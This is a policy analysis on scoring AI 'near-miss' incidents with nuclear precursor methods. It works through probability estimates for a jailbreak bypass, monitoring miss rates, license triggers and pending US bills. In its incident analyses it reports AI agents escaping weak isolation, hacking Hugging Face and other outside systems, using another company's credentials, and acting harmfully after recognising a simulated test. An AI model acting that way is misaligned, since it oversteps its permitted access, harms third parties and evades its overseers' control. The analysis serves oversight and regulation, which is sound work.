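The full ranking no longer holds. With equal weights, the bypass could be tied with the OpenAI event as the closest of the three to its end state, or it could be the farthest. With the second set of weights, it is farther than the OpenAI event but could be closer or farther than the Anthropic event. The bypass also has a different end state, so even a clear result would be hard to interpret.

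The other two events keep their order under both sets of weights, with the OpenAI event closer to a loss of control than the Anthropic one. Any other set of positive weights would give the same order, because every barrier that held in the OpenAI event also held in the Anthropic event, which had limits on access as well.

This result still depends on how an assessor marks the barriers. OpenAI's staff shut the agents down on 19 and 20 July, while some were still attacking the company's own systems. An assessor who treats the whole episode as one event could reasonably mark monitoring as having stopped it. In the Anthropic event, the model opened an account with an outside service and used another company's credentials, so limits on access could count as failed. With both changes, the OpenAI event scores 3 and 4 on the two sets of weights, while the Anthropic event scores 2 on each. The order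 reverses, again for any positive weights. An authority would gain more from setting clear rules for marking barriers than from debating their weights.

Both companies had switched off some safeguards on purpose. An NRC analyst would count these as unavailable, like a generator that is down for planned maintenance. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that switching off safeguards can matter a lot, since giving a model the instructions and software setup used in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

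The barrier method might also have been useful before the break-in. By 27 June, restraint, isolation and limits on access had failed, and the staff who saw the alert had let the run continue. The score would have been 2 with either set of weights, the same as two weeks later. But the leaders responding to the problem in early July hadn't yet understood how important the agents' messages were, so an assessor at the time might not have either.

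The score would also have left out how long the isolation had been unreliable. Agents first used this weakness to reach the internet on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in began. An NRC analyst would account for that time through the exposure period.

### The bypass as a probability

The NRC's method requires a probability for each step between the bypass and the end state. As an invented example, suppose a malicious user has a 0.1 chance of finding the bypass before the developer fixes it. Monitoring then has a 0.2 chance of failing to detect the user, and the attempt has a 0.001 chance of succeeding and killing many people.

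0.1 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000

The first input should be close to zero for the exact bypasses that UK AISI reported, because OpenAI fixed them before the public could use the model. The calculation makes more sense for a similar bypass in the released model. The NRC's analysts made a comparable choice for the St. Lucie power loss when they allowed for the chance that the reactor could have been running.

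Other values for the three inputs are equally defensible. The table uses a low and a high value for each, first changing all three together and then one at a time, with the other two at their original values.

| Inputs | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Original values (0.1, 0.2, 0.001) | 2 in 100,000 |
| All low (0.01, 0.05, 0.00001) | 5 in a billion |
| All high (0.5, 0.5, 0.01) | 2.5 in 1,000 |
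| Only the chance of discovery changes | 2 in a million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Only the chance that monitoring misses it changes | 5 in a million to 5 in 100,000 |
| Only the chance of success changes | 2 in 10 million to 2 in 10,000 |

The highest result is 500,000 times the lowest. The NRC counts an event as a precursor at 1 in a million and as a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000, and both thresholds fall inside that range. Depending on the inputs, the same bypass could be too minor to count or serious enough to report to Congress. The NRC also set those thresholds for core damage, so an AI regulator would need its own even if it knew the inputs exactly.

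The evidence on the chance of discovery is mixed. UK AISI's experts needed only hours. The research organization FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held against every attack it ran, with no universal bypass found for less than an estimated $14,000. Across the four models it tested, the cost of a reliable bypass varied more than a hundredfold. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes research that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four frontier models. The first input should therefore depend on the model and on how much money and skill the likely attackers have.

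Anthropic's new monitor would have missed one of the three incidents, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 91 percent for its true miss rate. Those incidents involved models acting on their own, and a monitor might do better or worse against a human attacker. The miss rate used in the scoring must also apply to attackers who have already found a bypass. Anyone skilled enough to do that may be better than most users at avoiding notice, so an average miss rate for all users could be too low.

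The chance of success is the weakest input, and the US government and Anthropic have already disagreed over a similar question. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's statement about a government directive on Fable 5, which the company believed was a response to an alleged bypass. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws. According to the company, other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

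If Anthropic was right, the score should include only the danger that the bypass added. The NRC's ΔCDP measures the same kind of increase. Suppose the attack in the example would have a 0.0009 chance of succeeding even without the bypass. The increase is then 0.0001, and the score falls from 2 in 100,000 to 2 in a million. A regulator would have to test what attackers can already do with other models before making this correction.

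### Results that hold for any inputs

Some comparisons between scores are more reliable than the scores themselves. If a developer halves the chance that monitoring misses a bypass and nothing else changes, the score halves, whatever the other two inputs are. An analyst can therefore compare possible fixes without knowing how likely the accident is.

Anthropic has measured something similar for restraint. In a simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. If those rates applied outside the simulation and the later barriers stayed equally reliable, replacing Mythos 5 with one of the newer models would divide the score by about 2.7. Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates outside the simulation, because the newer models acted harmfully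 only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

The calculation also shows that the chance of success is the input that most needs better evidence. An exact figure for it would narrow the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 500,000-fold to 500-fold, compared with 10,000-fold for an exact discovery figure and 50,000-fold for an exact monitoring figure. These results depend on the ranges chosen, but the chance of success would remain the largest source of uncertainty unless somebody could estimate it to within a factor of about 50.

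The class of the bypass and the ranking of the three events both change under some reasonable inputs. But the developers' own accounts leave little doubt that restraint and isolation failed in both the OpenAI and Anthropic tests while other safeguards were off. Those failures are enough to justify better isolation and live monitoring for such tests, whichever event came closer to a loss of control.

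### How well people and models agree

Researchers have tested whether people agree on how much harm an AI incident did, which is a simpler question. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read reports of 10 incidents. They rated the severity of 10 types of harm in each, which made 100 pairs of ratings. They also assigned each incident one of the EU AI Act's risk levels.

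The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of kappa, in which a disagreement of two steps counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Agreement between the reviewers was 0.31 out of 1 on severity ("fair" on the usual scale) and 0.56 on the EU risk level ("moderate"). The second figure is especially uncertain because it is based on only 10 pairs of ratings.

The researchers then gave the same reports to eight language models. Several matched the reviewers' final joint severity ratings at least as well as the two reviewers' initial ratings had matched each other. This comparison favors the models, because the reviewers reached the joint ratings by discussing their differences. Each reviewer's initial ratings would probably also have matched the joint ratings better than they matched the other reviewer's.

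The models did worse on the EU risk level, where four of the eight agreed with the reviewers less than chance would predict. After the researchers improved the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached or passed the human level on every measure. But they had developed the new instructions with the same 10 incidents, so they plan to check the result on other incidents.

Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent model. When the researchers repeated a question, it gave the same answer 94 percent of the time on average, compared with 69 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A consistent model could still repeat the same mistake, so a regulator would need to check its ratings against those of several people.

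Precursor scoring is probably harder than this task. The reviewers rated harm that the reports described, while a precursor scorer has to judge harm that might have happened and barriers that nobody tested. Before using the six-barrier table for anything important, a regulator could have trained assessors try it on the OpenAI and Anthropic events. If the assessors often disagreed about monitoring and limits on access, they couldn't reliably decide which event came closer to serious harm.

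### Yes-or-no tests in place of a score

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, avoid probabilities and weights altogether. Their framework, which they compared with the AI laws in place in April 2026, is meant to identify incidents that require governments to work together. An assessor goes through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
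2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it was military?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights get out, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should consider them together?
5. Did it do a recognized type of harm, and was the harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
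7. Did it do permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near-miss that revealed a weakness other systems or countries share?

The result is "escalate," "alert" or "discard." A yes to the third question leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt. The eighth can produce an alert even when no harm occurred, as Gomez and Machado specify in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*

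The GPT-5.6 bypass would probably get an alert because similar bypasses affect other models. It did no known harm, and it involved cyberattacks, which aren't on the list for immediate escalation. The result for the OpenAI event depends on what counts as losing control of a model. For days the company didn't know what its agents were doing to Hugging Face. If that counts, the event calls for immediate escalation. But staff could stop the runs once they investigated the July alert, so it may not count, and the event would then probably get an alert. The result for the Mythos 5 package depends on the same question.

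The framework avoids false precision, but a small disagreement about one definition can change the result. It also handles uncertainty more crudely than a probability can. Gomez and colleagues tried it on 10 incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. One discarded case was an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. A probability analyst could have kept that case on the list with a lower score.

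The severity test was also difficult to apply. Gomez and colleagues report that a wave of sexualized deepfake images passed it when they considered the images together, but didn't reach the required level in any single type of harm when they used the scale's numerical descriptions. They acknowledge that other assessors might make some of these judgments differently.

Under their fourth criterion, incidents with a common cause have their severity judged together. The NRC and European methods score each event separately, even if the same weakness caused several of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran cyberattack tests with safeguards off, in environments that were less isolated than they thought. Meta has disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. An assessor using the framework would check whether all these incidents had a common cause before scoring them.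 Gomez and colleagues took the idea from the EU's rules for financial companies, which must combine related computer failures when deciding whether an incident is serious enough to report.

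## From a score to a license review

The NRC uses its precursor scores to track trends and to report the most serious events to Congress, not to decide whether a plant keeps its license. The NRC says the program also aims to tell plant owners about risks that did not result from their own lapses, so that they can consider improvements.

Two other programs help determine what the agency does about a particular plant. They use the same plant models, but one measures the owner's failings and the other helps managers decide how large an inspection to order after an event.

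### What can follow from an event at a reactor

The Significance Determination Process gives each of an owner's lapses a color, based on how much it raised the probability of core damage.

| Color | Increase in the probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million |
| Red | More than 100 in a million |

The colors determine how closely the NRC oversees the plant. Under the rules before the 2026 revisions, a single White finding brought an extra inspection. More or worse findings moved the plant to higher levels of oversight, and at the highest the NRC could suspend or revoke the license. So a probability can eventually affect a reactor's license, but only through the owner's failings, and usually only after several.

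The event-response program works much faster. Analysts make a rough estimate of the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) within several days, before inspectors have established exactly what happened. Below about 1 in a million, the NRC normally sends no extra inspectors. As the estimate rises, the NRC can send a special inspection team, then a larger "augmented" team, and at around 1 in 1,000 a full incident investigation team. The ranges for these teams overlap, and managers also consider factors other than the probability. The NRC can act on a rough estimate because a mistake wastes little more than some inspectors' time.

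The precursor analysts can take longer, but if an event looks likely to reach 1 in 1,000, analysts from all three programs work on it together.

### Closeness without fault, and fault without closeness

The 2023 generator failure at Sequoyah shows why the NRC keeps these questions apart. The failure stayed on the precursor list after the NRC decided that no lapse by the owner had caused it. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) explains that the NRC found a minor violation, because the owner had not adequately established and followed its maintenance instructions, but could not directly attribute the failure to that violation.

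If a lapse had caused the failure, the higher of its two precursor scores, 1 in 100,000, would have been on the line between White and Yellow.

The reverse happened at the Cooper plant in Nebraska. The plant's instructions for rebuilding a cooling-water pump left out the manufacturer's directions for installing a bearing, and workers overtightened a nut when they replaced the pump in July 2022. A month later, a bearing overheated after the pump had run for about six hours. Inspectors found a clear lapse but rated it Green.

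Cases like Sequoyah are not rare. Of the precursors from 2015 to 2024, 49 percent had no inspection finding of White or worse, up from 31 percent in the ten years to 2016. Natural events such as hurricanes and high winds caused five of them. Among the precursors with inspection findings, the most likely causes of a large increase in risk were inadequate procedures and ineffective programs for correcting known problems. A regulator judging an organization, and not only an event, should therefore check whether the organization corrects the problems it already knows about.

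### Three triggers applied to one developer

An AI regulator could open a license review because of a high score alone, a high score combined with a failing by the developer, or a pattern of lower scores. A hypothetical developer with six events in a year can show how much the choice of trigger matters. All six events are scored against mass-casualty misuse, and the scores are illustrative.

In February, a supplier's faulty update disables the developer's filters for two hours. The developer had tested the update as the regulator required, but the fault appears only under live traffic. During those two hours a trained chemist happens to ask for help with a nerve agent and gets it, but does nothing with the answer. The event scores 1 in 1,000.

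Later in the year, the software that alerts staff to suspicious accounts crashes five times and stays down for about 10 hours each time. The staff restart it after each crash without repairing the underlying fault. Each outage scores 1 in 50,000.

| Trigger for a review | Supplier's faulty update | Five monitoring outages |
|---|---|---|
| A score of at least 1 in 10,000 | Review | No review |
| The same score, plus a failing by the developer | No review | No review |
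| Three events in a year from one uncorrected cause, each at least 1 in 100,000 | No review | Review after the third |

With the first trigger, the regulator reviews a developer for the one event it handled properly and ignores the neglect. However, this trigger lets the regulator act before working out who was at fault. An inquiry into the February event could also reveal that the developer depends too heavily on one supplier.

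The second trigger seems the fairest, but it would not open a license review here, because the serious event involved no failing and each outage falls below the threshold. The regulator could lower the threshold to 1 in 50,000, but it would then have to open a review for every minor lapse of that size.

The result also depends on what counts as one event. If the regulator treats the five outages as a single condition lasting 50 hours, their scores add up to 1 in 10,000 and the second trigger applies after all. That seems the better reading, since one unrepaired fault caused all five. NRC analysts similarly score a broken generator for the whole time it was out of service. The regulator would need to choose how to count events in advance, because a developer will prefer whichever way gives the lower score.

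The third trigger catches the neglect before the last two outages. But patterns also arise by chance. Suppose a developer has 20 safeguards, each of which fails once a year on average, at random and for unrelated reasons. The chance that a particular safeguard fails three or more times in a year is about 8 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 81 percent. If the regulator counted failures without looking at their causes, it would review this developer in most years. Requiring five failures would reduce the 81 percent to about 7 percent, but the regulator would have to wait for two more failures in cases of real neglect.

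It would be better to count a failure only if it has the same cause as an earlier one that the developer knew about and had time to fix. A regulator could then combine the second and third triggers. It would open a license review if the developer was at fault and either the score was high or the problem had returned after a warning. A high score without fault would lead to an investigation instead.

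### A graduated response

A license review is a heavy response to an uncertain score, so a regulator would also need lighter responses. The steps, thresholds and time limits below are illustrative. The suspension's 45-day limit comes from the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress.

| Step | Trigger | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The score could plausibly be 1 in 10,000 or higher | The developer hands over its logs and identifies the cause | 7 days |
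| Outside investigation | The best estimate is 1 in 10,000 or higher, or a known cause has produced a second event | An independent team examines the systems and interviews staff | 30 days |
| License review | Investigators find a failing, and either the score is high or the cause has recurred after a warning | The regulator decides whether the developer keeps its license, and on what conditions | 90 days |
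| Interim suspension | The danger is continuing and the developer can't or won't remove it | The developer stops or restricts use of the model | Expires after 45 days |

The supplier's faulty update would lead to an investigation, which would close after finding no failing. The regulator might still ask every developer that uses the supplier to install a second filter. The first monitoring outage would lead to a request for information if the uncertainty in its score was wide enough, the second to an investigation, and the third to a license review. The review could end with a modest condition, such as requiring the model to stop answering certain kinds of requests whenever the monitoring is down.

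Suspension needs a different test, because a precursor score describes an event that is already over. Once the supplier's update is reversed, a suspension would prevent nothing, even though the event scored 1 in 1,000. The monitoring fault scored only 1 in 50,000, but it accumulated that risk in 10 hours, a rate of 2 in a million per hour. If the software stayed down for 30 days and the risk accumulated evenly, the score would reach about 1 in 700, worse than the February event. A modest score can therefore justify a suspension if the developer has left the fault in place.

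### Who calculates the score, and how the developer can respond

The office that scores events should not also decide on licenses. The NRC's commissioners insisted on that separation in 1998. It would protect an AI regulator's analysts from officials who might press for a high score because they want to act against a developer, or for a low one because they have just approved its model.

Outside specialists could also do the scoring. The July FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a government-licensed verification organization, which would have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months on any weaknesses it found. It would therefore already know the developer's safeguards when an event occurred. But the developer would choose which verifier to retain, so a verifier with a reputation for high scores might lose clients. The regulator could reduce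 this problem by choosing the scorer.

The developer should see a preliminary score along with the event tree and every input, and have a fixed time to respond. Reactor owners get 30 days, which would also be a suitable period before an AI event's score becomes final. In the meantime, the regulator could use the preliminary score to request information or start an investigation, but a license review can wait for the final score.

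If an AI event's score falls below the threshold during a license review, the regulator should close the review unless a recurring failure still justifies it. The regulator should also publish the original and revised scores and explain the difference.

The July FRONTIER Act offers a fairly complete procedure for suspensions. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding.

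Each order would have to state what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. These protections matter more if the case rests on a probability, because a developer can't disprove that probability without knowing how the government arrived at it.

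### Objections to tying scores to licenses

A developer that could lose its license over a report has a reason not to file it. A licensing regulator needs to know whose event it is scoring, so it can't solve this problem by hiding who filed each report, the way aviation's voluntary system does.

A rough calculation shows what it would take to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose a license review costs a developer $50 million in delays and legal fees, and one report in five leads to a review. Filing a report then costs $10 million on average. If the developer hides the event, there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator finds out, opens a review and also imposes a penalty. The average cost of hiding the event is:

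0.1 × ($50 million + penalty)

Hiding the event costs less than $10 million on average unless the penalty is more than $50 million. The July FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow penalties of up to $1 million for each day that a violation continued. At that maximum rate, a developer would have to conceal an event for 50 days before the penalty reached $50 million. In this example, better audits that raised the chance of discovery to 20 percent would do as much as a $50 million penalty, because hiding the event would then cost $10 million on average even without a fine.

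The bill would also let members of the public report incidents confidentially, and employees could presumably use the same channel. The regulator could further encourage disclosure by not counting the first report of a problem toward a pattern. The developer would then gain by reporting early, as long as it also fixed the problem. These measures would help less with a single grave event that was plainly the developer's fault, because the developer would still be tempted to hide it.

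Another objection is that a numerical score can seem more precise than it is. The illustrative score for the GPT-5.6 bypass, for example, could be anywhere from 5 in a billion to 2.5 in 1,000. The graduated response addresses this by requiring more certainty at each step. The bypass's score could plausibly exceed 1 in 10,000, which would justify a request for information, but the original estimate of 2 in 100,000 would not justify an investigation.

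There may be too little evidence to take most AI events past that first step. The process would then rely largely on the rule about recurring causes, because engineers can often establish that the same fault has returned without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

Developers will also contest the inputs, as the nuclear industry did for the Browns Ferry fire. An AI regulator could prevent some of these disputes by settling the inputs in advance. A developer applying for a license would submit a failure rate for each safeguard, with supporting test results, and the scorer would use those rates to score any later event.

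If the developer had no evidence for a safeguard, the scorer would treat it as failed. Suppose a developer says its staff would catch 95 percent of dangerous users but has never tested this. Without credit for the staff, the score would be 20 times higher than if the scorer accepted the claim, so the developer would have a strong reason to test it. The developer would also have a reason to choose easy tests, so the regulator would need to run some unannounced tests of its own.

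Finally, a careful score may arrive too late. On 23 January 2024, South Texas Unit 1 had a problem with two relief valves on its steam generators. The owner's report is dated 1 April. The precursor analysts finished on 1 July, 160 days after the event, and concluded that it was not a precursor. An AI developer could have replaced the model being scored in that time.

Rough early estimates, like those the NRC uses to choose an inspection team, are a partial answer. AI investigators also have an advantage over nuclear ones because they can sometimes replay the event, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 package incident. A license belongs to the developer, whose practices outlast any one model. In the invented example, the developer would probably use the same faulty monitoring software on its next model.

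### Where the law stands in December 2026

No US law in force requires a license to train or release a frontier model, so a precursor score cannot yet trigger a license review. A 2023 framework from Sen. Blumenthal's office proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, citing GPT-4 as an example. To qualify, a developer would have had to maintain several safety programs, including one for reporting adverse incidents. A developer could have lost its license for failing to run the reporting program, but the framework did not make an incident itself a ground for review.

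Congress now has several bills that would give the government power over particular models:

| Bill | Main power | When the government could use it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approve or refuse a model | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Block a release, or order a halt in an emergency | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous, or the danger is serious and immediate |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | When a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
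| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a company to shut down a model | In certain emergencies |

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the only one of the four bills with a full licensing system. Independent verification organizations would do the testing, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

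The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them, and would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, also lists incident reporting, civil penalties and due process for developers. The emergency powers would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider that much too long given how quickly AI is advancing.

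The AI Kill Switch Act would give its kill-switch power to the Department of Homeland Security (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*). Its sponsors presented it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as a response to that event. In October, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

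The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to making a no-harm event matter, but it creates no developer license that such an event could put under review. Instead, large developers would have to register each year and pay a fee. They would also have to report some events that harmed nobody, such as a theft of model weights. The official in charge would have to review each report, but not whether the developer may continue. An emergency order would require a present or impending risk of catastrophe. A near-miss could be evidence of that risk, but would not be enough if the danger had passed.

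Under this bill, the government would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks, even if nobody had been hurt. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This is close to a trigger that combines a dangerous event with a failing, except that it applies to the verifier rather than the developer. A similar rule for developers could depend on whether they had known about a weakness and left it unrepaired.

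The published descriptions of the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts contain no trigger based on near-misses. Both bills focus on how dangerous a model is, usually before release, and a near-miss could presumably influence that judgment. Congress could add an explicit trigger or let the new regulator write one. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would now override stronger state laws. A state could therefore create its own near-miss trigger. That would be harder under a separate Senate draft from September, which would let the federal government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

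Even without a licensing law, the federal government has some control over model releases. In July 2026 it was close to finishing a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as in effect formalizing what the Trump administration was already doing.

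Under an informal system, a government can respond to an event that caused no harm even if no rule calls for a response, as the government may have done with the alleged bypass of Anthropic's Fable 5. With a published scoring method and a right to comment, the company and the government could at least have argued over the same calculation.
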